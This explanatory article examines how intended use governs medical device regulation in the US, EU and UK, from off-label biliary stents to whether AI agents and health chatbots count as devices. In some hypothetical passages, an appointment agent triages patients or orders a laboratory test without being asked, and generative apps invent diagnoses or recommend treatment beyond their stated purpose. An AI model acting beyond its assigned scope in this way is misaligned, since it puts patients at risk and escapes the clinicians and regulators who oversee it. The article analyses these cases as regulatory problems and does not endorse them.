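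If the device passes both tests, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate, which sometimes requires clinical data. The manufacturer cannot rely on one predicate for intended use and another for technology. If the device fails either test, it automatically falls into Class III, and the manufacturer needs premarket approval or, for a device of lower risk, a De Novo classification. New intended uses account for only about 10 per cent of the FDA's findings that a device is not equivalent.

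Congress told the FDA to use the proposed labelling to determine a device's intended use in a 510(k) review. The one exception relevant to excess capability is that the FDA can clear a device with limitations if people are reasonably likely to use it for something the labelling does not mention and that use could cause harm.

### One word in a sepsis product

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads vital signs and laboratory results and flags patients who may have sepsis. The company describes the software as a product "to aid in the diagnosis of sepsis", and later considers dropping "aid in" and claiming that the software diagnoses sepsis.

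Sepsis is clearly a critical condition on the IMDRF's grid. Software that aids its diagnosis counts as driving clinical management and falls in category III, but software that makes the diagnosis falls in category IV.

The EU class depends on how one reads Rule 11. A literal reading puts both versions in class III, because a doctor who wrongly rules out sepsis may cause a death. EU guidance on software applies the rule less strictly by using the IMDRF's grid, which would put the aid in class IIb and the diagnostic version in class III.

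In the United States, the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Sepsis ImmunoScore* created a Class II device type for software that helps health care providers predict or diagnose sepsis. The company could use Sepsis ImmunoScore as its predicate. The FDA describes the type as an adjunct that must not be the "sole determining factor" in assessing a patient, and its product database also excludes monitoring a patient's response to treatment. The company's first version fits this description, but the second probably does not. The FDA could find that the second version has a new intended use, which would automatically place it in Class III.

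Changing "diagnose" to "predict" would make much less difference in the United States, because the device type covers both. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher, told MedTech Dive that many in the industry saw a distinction between saying a patient has sepsis and predicting it, but that the FDA seemed to regard a risk score as a device too.

The company has not changed the code in any of these cases. Assigning different risk classes is defensible if clinicians use the two versions differently, since they are more likely to catch an error in an aid. But a busy nurse may treat every flag as a diagnosis regardless of the label, and then the lower class is based on a check that nobody is making.

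### How broad can an intended use be?

A scalpel's manufacturer does not have to list every operation the scalpel can be used for. The FDA accepts what it calls "tool type" indications, such as cutting tissue or imaging the body, which name no disease or group of patients. Surgical lasers have a similarly general intended use. They are meant to incise, excise, ablate and vaporise soft tissue, and the FDA has treated tattoo removal as part of that use.

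This looks like a promising precedent for general-purpose AI, but it has limits. In the FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), the agency explained when a manufacturer that has clearance for a general use can add a specific one without going through premarket approval. It declined to set a fixed rule and listed seven considerations:

- Does the specific use bring risks that the general use does not?
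- Does it have a much greater effect on public health, for example because many more people would undergo it?
- Does the medical community already understand it as part of the general use?
- Can the same measures of success serve for both?
- Is the device a tool that helps the physician with a task, or is it the treatment itself?
- Does the specific use depend on another product that the general use does not usually need?
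- Has the manufacturer changed the design in a way that makes the device less suitable for its other uses?

The FDA's decisions show how it applies these considerations. It let the maker of a carbon dioxide laser for resurfacing skin also claim that the laser removes wrinkles, because the goal of restoring the skin was much the same. It did not let the maker of an excimer laser for cutting soft tissue claim that the laser corrects short-sightedness by reshaping the eye. That use could damage a patient's vision, would attract millions of people, and required eyesight tests that were irrelevant to other laser surgery. The FDA also let an ultrasound maker claim that its scanner could show tendons and nerves, but not that it could help distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions, because a wrong answer might lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. The FDA notes that it clears the vast majority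 of requests to add such claims.

The comparison with a scalpel is a weak argument for letting a company describe an agent as a tool for working with clinical information and leave the rest to the doctor. Cutting is much the same physical act on different tissues, a laboratory can test sharpness, and the surgeon decides where to cut. Clinical questions vary much more. Good performance on drug interactions is little evidence of how the agent will handle chest pain, and the agent itself may choose which question to answer next. In one conversation it could go from retrieving a scan to recommending against a biopsy, the step that the FDA refused to treat as part of general ultrasound imaging.

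The other schemes are even stricter. A purpose that covers any condition includes critical ones, so the IMDRF's grid would put an agent that aids diagnosis in at least category III. The British regulator tends to interpret vague statements broadly, which would also increase the evidence required.

The bedside monitor that measures several vital signs may be a better American precedent. The FDA can find the combination equivalent if each measurement has a predicate and none interferes with the others. A company could likewise list ten functions for its agent and find a predicate for each. Ruling out interference would be difficult, because the functions may all rely on the same model, and retraining it to improve one could make another worse.

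### Why risk management needs a list of uses

The intended use also determines which risks a manufacturer looks for in a device. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks, the manufacturer starts with the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It identifies the hazards in each, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds controls, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It keeps checking after sale and repeats the process as new information arrives. The uses have to be few or similar enough for someone to work through them.

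Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, argue that general capabilities break the process of setting the risk class and required evidence by intended use. They imagine a language model that helps general practitioners decide whether to refer patients aged 40 to 85 for suspected lung cancer. The doctor uploads a chest X-ray and patient records, then types a question. One doctor asks for a report on possible cancer, and another asks the model to rule out a lung abscess. The model answers both, so the product is now being used for lung disease in general.

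The second problem they describe is estimating risk. The model may invent symptoms missing from the patient's notes, and nobody can say how often this will happen across all the questions doctors might ask. The manufacturer then has to rank the error by severity alone, much as it would if it followed the IMDRF's advice to assume failure. If it assumes the worst outcome every time, the product looks unusable, but if it treats invented symptoms as normal for language models, it may underestimate the danger. Further training can correct some errors, but it may also make the model better at tasks outside the intended use without reducing its tendency to invent things.

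The third problem is monitoring after sale. Unlike a broken sensor, a fluent answer about the wrong disease may not look like a malfunction. The manufacturer also has to work out whether a new pattern of use still fits the purpose it originally assessed.

Under EU law, the manufacturer's own material defines a product's intended purpose. A doctor's question can't create a new one, although Onitiu and colleagues sometimes write as though it could. The abscess question is better described as use outside the intended purpose. Their argument still holds, because the manufacturer must deal with foreseeable misuse, and there is no obvious limit to the foreseeable misuses of a product that accepts any question. However, they work through a hypothetical product and do not show that a real manufacturer's risk assessment failed.

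Onitiu and colleagues propose that the manufacturer first explore what the model can do in a given kind of task, such as answering questions, and then use the results to refine the intended use. The manufacturer would specify which questions the product is for, how users should phrase them, and which remaining risks are tolerable for each task. The researchers present this as an addition to the existing process, which would keep its current stages.

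### Limiting the finished product

A manufacturer sells a finished product, which can be much narrower than the model inside it. The maker of the lung cancer software could remove the box for typed questions, accept only an X-ray and a short form about symptoms, and return one of three recommendations on referral. The model might still contain knowledge about abscesses, but a doctor could not ask for it. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product shows that a company can build a foundation model into a device with a single stated purpose.

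Onitiu and colleagues accept part of this reply. They mention restricting a model to a defined scope and blocking answers outside it, and they welcome the trend towards smaller, specialised models. A narrow product gives the manufacturer a manageable list of situations to check for errors, but they point out that specialised models still produce made-up information.

The evidence required also depends on how the manufacturer sets the limit. If the product cannot receive a question about abscesses, the manufacturer can reasonably leave that question off its list. If the product accepts the question and relies on instructing the model to refuse, the question stays on the list as foreseeable misuse, and the manufacturer needs evidence that the refusal works.

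The stricter kind of limit is available for agents too. The company behind the appointment agent could restrict it to the calendar, remove its ability to run code and limit receptionists to a fixed set of requests. It could then assess the risks much as it would for older scheduling software. But the clinic could no longer give the agent a loosely worded goal, such as filling cancelled slots sensibly, and being able to do that may be why it wanted an agent.

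## What happens when people use a device outside its intended use?

A manufacturer that states a narrow purpose for its product can't make customers keep to it. In the United States, a doctor may use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed. A surgeon who puts a stent cleared for bile ducts into a leg artery breaks no device law, although the stent's manufacturer isn't allowed to advertise it for arteries.

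### Why off-label use is mostly lawful in the United States

In 1997, Congress wrote into law doctors' freedom to use a device outside its intended use. Under section 396, the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to "prescribe or administer any legally marketed device to a patient for any condition" within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The section leaves in place the FDA's power to restrict how a device is sold or labelled, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

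The FDA regulates what companies sell, and the states license doctors. Patients often need a treatment that no company has sought approval for, perhaps because the condition is rare or a trial would cost too much. Off-label use accounted for about 21 per cent of prescriptions for 160 common drugs, according to figures from the physician Randall Stafford that a federal appeals court cited in *United States v. Caronia* (2d Cir. 2012).

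A manufacturer that promotes an off-label use gives the FDA evidence that it intends that use. If the use is a major change from the one the FDA cleared, the manufacturer needs a new clearance before selling the device for that purpose. Selling without one is a misdemeanour even if nobody meant to deceive, as the First Circuit explained in *United States v. Facteau* (2023).

Manufacturers can still give doctors some information about unapproved uses. In *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (January 2025), the FDA said it would not treat such a communication, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use if the company met certain conditions. The company may share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks or material from online reference works, and may add its own presentation of the findings. The studies must be scientifically sound,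 and the company must include what a doctor needs to judge their strengths and weaknesses. The policy covers only communications to licensed professionals who treat individual patients. At publication, the FDA marked the document as not for current implementation because the government was still reviewing its information-collection provisions.

### The free-speech limit

The First Amendment also limits how far the government can punish promotion of unapproved uses. Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative the FDA had approved for certain symptoms of narcolepsy. In 2005 a doctor secretly working with federal investigators recorded him promoting it for fibromyalgia and chronic pain. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, but the Second Circuit threw out the conviction by two votes to one because prosecutors had treated his speech itself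 as the crime.

The majority objected that the government allowed the off-label use but forbade manufacturers from making truthful statements about it, while academics and other doctors could say the same things. It suggested alternatives, including stronger warnings, caps on off-label prescriptions, and bans on especially dangerous uses.

The ruling covers only truthful promotion of approved drugs whose off-label use is lawful. The majority assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors may use promotion as evidence of a product's intended use. Judge Debra Ann Livingston, who dissented, did not see how the majority's reasoning would ever allow this, and thought that reasoning undermined a century of drug regulation built on intended use.

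Later courts have ruled more favorably for the government, as the Food and Drug Law Institute's *U.S. v. Facteau* describes. The defendants were two executives of Acclarent, the company behind the sinus spacer whose holes the FDA has cited as evidence of intent. They had marketed the spacer for delivering a steroid, although the FDA had cleared it for use with saline. At a conference that Acclarent sponsored, a surgeon showed that saline ran straight out of it. The First Circuit upheld the convictions, with fines of $1 million and $500,000. According to the case summary in Justia's *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the court held that using promotional speech as evidence of intended use did not implicate the First Amendment. A company that relies on *Caronia* therefore takes a considerable risk, because prosecutors can use its promotional speech as evidence of its device's intended use.

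### Clearing a device with a warning

Section 513(i)(1)(E) of the Act lets the FDA clear a device with limitations when a harmful use outside the proposed labelling is reasonably likely. The official in charge of device review can require a statement about that use on the label, regardless of what the manufacturer intended.

*Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002), the FDA's instructions to its staff, says that a device's design, or published literature about it or a similar device, might raise the suspicion that it will be used outside its intended use. The company can discuss the concern with the FDA official, redesign the device, or ask for a written decision. The resulting letter clears the device only if the label carries the limitation, and the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) clearance to change or remove it. Later devices that use this one as their predicate should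 get the same limitation.

This is probably the closest American device law comes to regulating excess capability, because a design that makes a harmful use likely can be enough to trigger the process. But the FDA can require only wording on the label. If the company accepts the wording and the device is otherwise equivalent to its predicate, the FDA has to clear it. The power also applies only to devices in 510(k) review, which the clinic's appointment agent would never enter.

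Even if an agent did go through review, the FDA would have to specify which uses to warn against. A reviewer can foresee that a surgeon might put a stent in the wrong kind of vessel. But for an agent that can read scans, adjust doses and write treatment plans, the warning would be either very long or too general to be much use.

Biliary stents and mapping catheters accounted for most of the cases in which the FDA found harmful off-label use reasonably likely, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Off-Label Use Concerns Focus On Biliary Stents, Mapping Catheters*.

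### Bile duct stents in blood vessels

A biliary stent is a small metal tube that holds open a bile duct blocked by cancer. In *Off-Label Medical Device Use* (Endovascular Today, 2003), FDA reviewer Dorothy Abel, giving her own views, wrote that these patients typically had about six months to live, so the stent's long-term durability was not a significant concern. Manufacturers could get 510(k) clearance for a biliary stent without clinical data, while a stent for blood vessels needed premarket approval, with clinical data and more extensive laboratory tests.

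Abel noted that the FDA had cleared only a couple of biliary stents in 1994, and that almost 30 new ones became available in 2001. She doubted that blocked bile ducts had become so much more common, and thought it more likely that doctors were putting the stents in blood vessels.

Many doctors thought they had good reason to use devices off-label. Christopher White, a cardiologist in New Orleans, told Cardiology News (2008) that he could not treat his patients without off-label stents. His team had placed about 30 of them in the subclavian artery, which runs beneath the collarbone, and he did not expect anyone ever to get a stent approved for that artery.

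The FDA has put limitations on biliary stents since 1998, according to its *Metal Expandable Biliary Stents* (2019). The label must say that the stent's safety and effectiveness in the vascular system have not been established, and the word "biliary" must appear prominently near the trade name on every box and pouch.

Doctors continued to use biliary stents off-label, placing a million of them in peripheral blood vessels from 2003 to 2006, according to Cardiology News. The cardiologist William Maisel studied the malfunctions and injuries reported to the FDA in that period. Off-label use accounted for 841 of the 1,036 malfunctions and 493 of the 561 clinical adverse events. In two-thirds of the adverse events, part of the product stayed in the body or the patient needed an unplanned further procedure. Another 18 per cent involved an injured blood vessel. Strokes and threatened limb loss each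 made up 3 per cent, as did deaths, of which there were roughly fifteen.

These figures are a poor guide to how dangerous the practice was. The rate of about one adverse event for every 2,000 off-label implants probably understates the risk, because many complications never reach the database. The large off-label share may partly reflect how many of the stents doctors were putting in blood vessels. Maisel concluded that nobody really knew how safe the stents were there.

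In March 2007 the FDA met with as many as 30 manufacturers, presented the adverse events, and told them that their websites were promoting the unapproved use. Over the next year it received 13 applications to test biliary stents in certain blood vessels, compared with seven in 2006. Lawsuits against companies were less reliable. MedTech Dive notes that in 2016 Abbott defeated a former sales representative's lawsuit, which had sought as much as $1 billion over the company's marketing of bile duct stents.

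The share of incident reports on these stents that involved off-label use fell from about 90 per cent in the early 2000s to less than 40 per cent a decade later. Pressure on the manufacturers and the arrival of stents approved for particular blood vessels probably helped. The warning label seems to have done little by itself, since it had been in place for almost a decade before the FDA confronted the companies. This was also an easy case for a warning, because the FDA knew in advance which unapproved use to expect.

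### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU device law has no direct equivalent of section 396. The MDR regulates devices and largely leaves medical practice to the member states, so a doctor's freedom to depart from the instructions depends on national law and professional standards. But Article 7 forbids manufacturers from suggesting uses outside the intended purpose covered by the conformity assessment.

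Annex I of the MDR also requires manufacturers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Annex XIV, one aim of clinical follow-up after a device goes on sale is to find systematic misuse or off-label use, so that the manufacturer can check whether its stated purpose is still correct. A manufacturer that found doctors were placing most of its biliary stents in arteries would have trouble defending its stated purpose. In Great Britain, manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse, and rules in force since June 2025 require them to collect and analyse experience with their devices in use.

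Much of the responsibility for off-label use moves to the clinician or hospital. In the United States, according to Endovascular Today, the doctor becomes responsible for judging whether the device is suitable, and the doctor or the institution assumes the liability. The MHRA warns British hospitals that they may become liable if they use a device against the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer may still be liable too, particularly if it encouraged the use.

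Under Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. One improvised treatment probably doesn't count as such a change. A hospital's decision to adopt a sepsis alert as its standard screening tool for heart failure would be more likely to count.

### Who has to report harm

Regulators learn about harmful off-label use largely through ordinary incident reports. An American manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it had a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' private offices don't have to report either. In the EU and Great Britain, manufacturers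 generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less time for deaths and serious threats to public health.

American duties to report device incidents apply even to off-label use, but someone has to connect the harm with the device. A stent that has slipped out of place will show up on a scan. If the appointment agent moves a patient with a worsening infection down the waiting list, the clinic sees only a patient who got sicker before the appointment, and nobody may think to check the agent's logs. If the agent is not legally a device, these duties don't apply at all.

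### Three assumptions that agents strain

Off-label use is tolerable because a trained, accountable person decides on it, each decision concerns one patient, and the product does not choose its own use. Section 396 reflects the first two assumptions by protecting a practitioner who is treating a patient. It does not state the third because Congress had no reason to in 1997.

A surgeon who puts a biliary stent in an artery has trained for years, can examine the patient, and may be sued or lose a licence over a reckless decision. When the appointment agent ranks waiting patients by how ill they seem, no such person has made the decision. The clinic may be liable for the result, but liability does not supply the missing medical judgement. A doctor could supply it by reviewing the ranking before the receptionist calls anyone, provided the doctor has enough time and information to disagree with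 it. Section 396 does not appear to protect the agent's choice, because the agent is not a practitioner. That doesn't make the choice unlawful, because device law mainly restricts what companies sell, and the company never sold a triage product.

Even before agents, the assumption that each decision concerns one patient was weak. Endovascular Today treats off-label use as a matter for physicians when it is fairly infrequent and case by case, and for the FDA and the manufacturer once it becomes regular. The use of a million stents in blood vessels is well past that point, but that use grew over years through the separate decisions of many doctors. Suppose 300 clinics use the same appointment agent and each fills 20 cancelled slots a day. A flaw in how the agent weighs chest pain could then affect 6,000 decisions a day, and a single update could introduce it at every clinic. Ranking also always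 affects more than one patient, because moving someone up the list moves someone else down.

A warning label is also less effective when an agent chooses its own next task. A surgeon can read "biliary" on the box before choosing where to put the stent, but a clinician who has read an agent's label may not know when the agent has chosen its next task. The developer could put the warning in the agent's instructions instead, but would then need evidence that the warning works there.

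The ban on promotion also becomes harder to apply. If the agent offers to rank patients by urgency and the receptionist accepts, it is unclear whether the manufacturer has promoted triage. The American rule on intent covers statements by a company's representatives, but neither *Caronia* nor *Facteau* involved a product that could make its own offers.

The problem is different for a lay user with no clinician present. Suppose a man with diabetes uses an app for insulin instructions and asks it whether his chest pain is only heartburn. He chose this use himself, and his decision concerns only his own care, even if thousands of other people ask the same question. But he lacks the medical training to recognise a plausible wrong answer, and no professional is accountable for his decision to rely on it.

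American law gives manufacturers less protection in this situation. Section 396 does not cover the man's decision, and the FDA's policy on scientific communications covers only those made to health care providers. The 2021 protection for manufacturers that merely know of an off-label use doesn't apply either, so if the app's maker learns that patients are relying on it for advice about chest pain, the FDA could use that knowledge as evidence of a new intended use. Labelling rules are also stricter. A device sold directly to the public generally needs directions that a layperson can follow safely, while the FDA exempts prescription devices such as biliary stents from that requirement if they meet certain conditions. Such directions would be difficult to write for an app that will answer almost any medical question.

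## When does a general-purpose AI product become a medical device?

Someone who asks an insulin app about chest pain is using a medical device, but many people would ask a general chatbot instead, which its maker sells for drafting emails, planning holidays and almost anything else. Regulators have long had rules for general-purpose products, but mostly on the assumption that the product does not give medical answers by itself.

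### Platforms and the products built on them

A laptop does not become a medical device when a radiologist reads scans on it, because its maker sells it as a computer. The same reasoning covers office software, laboratory glassware and other general-purpose products that nobody promotes for medical use. But a tumour-detection program written for that laptop is a medical device, because the company that makes it intends it for medical use.

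The FDA treats foundation models much like laptops. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's digital health advisory committee, says developers generally do not intend these models for use as devices, but a manufacturer that builds a medical product on one may have made a device. The manufacturer is then responsible for the whole product, including the model, even though it may be unable to find out how the developer trained it. The developer may also change the model later, which the FDA warned could affect the intended use of the finished device.

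EU law has a similar rule. Hauglid and Mahler explain in *Doctor Chatbot* (2023) that software is not a medical device if its purpose is too generic, and that EU guidance requires a medical use directed at individual patients. A program that searches thousands of records for new patterns is therefore not covered by device law. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

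This division of responsibility works well when one company makes the platform and another makes the medical product. It is less helpful for ChatGPT, because OpenAI both develops the model and sells the finished product to the public. No second company gives ChatGPT a medical purpose, so its status depends on how OpenAI describes and designs it.

### The exclusions Congress wrote for software

Congress added the software exclusions in 2016, in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists five: administrative support, healthy-lifestyle software, electronic patient records, some clinical decision support, and software for transferring, storing, converting or displaying data. The exclusions apply to individual functions, so one product can contain both excluded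 and regulated ones. The appointment agent's calendar work would stay outside device law even if its maker added a triage feature that the FDA regulated.

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone make a decision about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for excluding it, all of which the software must meet:

1. Its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
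2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The first two conditions concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A chatbot whose maker invited doctors to upload pictures of moles for assessment would therefore fail the first condition, however cautious its answers.

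The third condition is the main obstacle for consumer products because it covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA holds that software meets the definition of a device if it gives patients or caregivers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The agency may still choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk software.

The fourth condition is hard to meet for anyone building on a foundation model. The FDA recommends that the maker describe how it developed and tested the software, what data it relied on, and how the software reached its recommendation for the particular patient. A program that matches a patient's record to a published guideline can show the guideline and the matching facts, but the maker of a product based on someone else's language model may not know what data the model learned from. The FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review,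 so a product that quotes its sources for each recommendation might qualify. The doctor would still need to be able to check that the recommendation came from those sources.

The doctor also needs time to check the software's recommendation. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device even if it shows the reasons for its alerts.

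Software that meets all four conditions is still a device if it meets the legal criteria for Class III. The government can also remove the exclusion from a particular function, after public comment, if it finds that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new guidance on decision support and on wellness products. It reissued the decision support guidance on 29 January with a minor correction.

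Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software failed the third condition if it gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, it now intends not to enforce the device rules. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the changes to this condition perhaps the most substantive, but "a bit confusing".

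In the FDA's examples, a small change in what software does can determine whether the FDA regulates it. The FDA would not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. Similarly, software can draft a summary with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, for a professional to review and finalise, but the FDA would regulate the software if it analysed the scan itself.

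The new policy is awkward to apply to generative products because someone has to decide when only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples is software that usually offers several diagnoses but gives a single one when the alternatives are highly improbable. A reviewer could inspect the rule a conventional program uses to shorten the list, but a language model has no such rule, so its maker would need to show by testing that the model gives a single answer only when the case justifies one.

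The wellness guidance is more lenient than the FDA's position in its 2025 dispute with Whoop. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) also lists oxygen saturation, blood glucose and heart rate variability. The readings must be for wellness only, pose no safety risk, and not substitute for an FDA-authorised device.

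These conditions fit a wristband that reports a few numbers better than a chatbot that will discuss what the numbers mean. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the technologies that lacked clear rules, and describes the 2026 update as only partly addressing the problem.

### The same stated use, a new function

In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA acknowledged that generative AI can make the limits of a product's intended use hard to confirm. A model that can take on new and varied tasks may produce output its maker did not plan for. If the maker does not control that output well enough, the FDA may be unable to determine whether the product is a medical device or what its risk class is.

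In one of the FDA's examples, a user enters a herb and a drug into an app. The app reports whether the medical literature describes an interaction between them and summarises the type of interaction. The FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against such an app because the risk is low.

Suppose the developer rebuilds the app with a generative model but keeps the stated use the same. The FDA described two risks. The app might give false information about an interaction, or it might find a real interaction and then direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug. The agency treated the second as a new device function. The app would be recommending treatment instead of just looking up information, even though the developer had made no new claim and the patient had asked the same question.

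The FDA wrote that a poorly controlled product may behave outside its stated use in ways that would attract the agency's oversight. It did not say that the app would legally become a device as soon as this happened. Under the American test of objective intent, one stray recommendation would be weak evidence that the developer meant the app to recommend treatment. The evidence would be stronger if the app recommended treatment regularly and the developer knew but did nothing to stop it.

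The agency gave a similar example about software that summarises consultations. The model could invent a diagnosis that neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned and include it in the summary, even though the maker sold the software only for taking notes.

The FDA acknowledged that nobody can test every input such a product might receive, and suggested combining review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It also advised developers to consider whether generative AI is the right tool at all. That advice makes sense for the herb app, because a searchable database could list known interactions but could not invent one or suggest a substitute. It is less useful for a product whose main attraction is open-ended conversation. The briefing paper was for discussion only, and the FDA said it was neither draft nor final guidance.

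### A British workshop on two real products

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on the same problem as part of its AI Airlock, a programme for working through regulatory questions with real products. Participants included people from industry, the NHS, academia and patient groups. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their views and states that it is "not an MHRA policy position".

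One of the products came from TORTUS, whose software transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. TORTUS has declared it a Class I device. Delegates at the workshop discussed when such software stops documenting a decision and starts helping to make it, which would probably put it in a higher class. They also worried that mistakes in the notes would become more serious as the software was more closely integrated with patient records, and that clinicians might stop checking the notes as they became more accurate.

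The other product was Nu, a health coach based on a language model. Its maker, the digital health company Numan, treats it as a wellness tool, not a medical device, but wanted it to explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought the use of personal medical data was a key factor. Nu would approach the boundary of being a medical device when it began to interpret an individual's results to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or when Numan claimed that it did. Delegates could not tell from the current rules whether telling someone that they are anaemic, rather than that they have low iron, amounts to a diagnosis.

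The delegates identified wording that tends to imply a product's intended purpose is medical. The verbs included "diagnose", "prescribe" and "screen", but also "analyse", "assess", "estimate", "evaluate" and "reduce". References to a disease or disorder and outputs about changing a dose or treatment were also signs. The delegates did not think single words could settle the question. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication.

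They also looked at the wording of the model's answers. They thought "You have this disease" was medical advice but "You may have this disease" was not, because it left the decision to the user. This is probably the weakest of their suggestions. A developer could add "may" to every answer without making the product safer, and a frightened user might not notice the difference. The distinction also fits poorly with existing MHRA guidance, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson.

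Delegates were more persuasive about disclaimers. They thought one such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient when a model gives definitive new medical information, and that the product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide its status. This would be a considerable change, because UK law starts from the manufacturer's own material.

Delegates proposed that companies whose products fall just outside the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they prevent it from gradually gaining new functions. The maker of the appointment agent could write one, and a clinic could compare it with what the agent does. But the MHRA would not enforce the statement, because the product would not be a device.

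### The MHRA's rules for ambient voice products

The MHRA has published formal guidance on products like the one from TORTUS. The MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) works through nine examples, all built on software that turns speech into text or other output. Six of them show where the agency draws the line:

| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | No |
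| Does exactly the same, but the maker claims it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses, alongside disclaimers | Yes |
| Drafts a report and suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results | Yes |
| Saves its notes without review, then chooses and orders follow-up tests | Yes |

The first two products work identically, so advertising alone can turn a note-taking tool into a medical device. The maker of the "insights" product says it only summarises, but the MHRA gives more weight to a feature the maker designed, displayed and promoted. Disclaimers do not help when the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere.

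On these examples, a tool that only transcribes and summarises would not be a device, although TORTUS has registered its product as one. A tool that provides decisive information for a diagnosis falls in class IIa, and an approved body must certify it. A small change in function can therefore mean that a product previously outside device regulation needs outside assessment.

The MHRA also says in its guidance that misuse and unintended outputs of a generative product "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". But it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect given how the manufacturer presents the product. It considers warnings the least effective control, and says manufacturers should first try to design the risk out.

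The agent that orders tests is the closest of the nine to the appointment agent, but the MHRA assumes that its maker designed it to make those decisions. If the appointment agent ordered a blood test through a connection to the laboratory system without being told to, the order would look more like an unintended output. The clinic would have an agent doing the work of a medical device, while the manufacturer could argue that the agent's intended purpose was still scheduling.

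### Consumer health chatbots

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that lets users connect medical records and wellness apps. The company said the product was meant to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment. People do not necessarily use chatbots that way. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) notes that people seeking personal health information have described chatbots as their therapist or doctor.

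The FDA's written policy is stricter than its commissioner's comments suggest. In the 2024 briefing paper, the agency said it intends to regulate software as a device if it analyses a patient's information and gives that patient a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The 2026 decision support guidance also treats recommendations to patients as a device function. But when the new guidance came out, Commissioner Marty Makary told Fox News that the FDA would not try to shut down a product like ChatGPT or Google over one inaccurate result if it was "simply providing information". Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) also quotes him saying the agency must promote these products while guarding against "major safety concerns".

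Makary's comment was about enforcement and did not change the legal definition of a device. It also leaves open when a chatbot is doing more than providing information. A general explanation of what a high potassium result means is close to a textbook's. But if the chatbot reads the user's own result, compares it with their prescriptions and advises them to stop taking a tablet, it is recommending treatment.

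Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) argue in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* that language-model applications that give laypeople decision support would qualify as medical devices under existing EU and US rules. They searched app stores and the web in November 2024 and listed 16 health applications on or close to the market, including some for professionals and some for record-keeping. None was authorised as a medical device in either jurisdiction.

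The main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with an estimated five million or more downloads. Its GPT-4-based chatbot, "AI Doctor", let users choose among characters presented as specialists in different fields and spend credits to ask questions. The app displayed a disclaimer when users first opened it, but the chatbot did not repeat it in every conversation.

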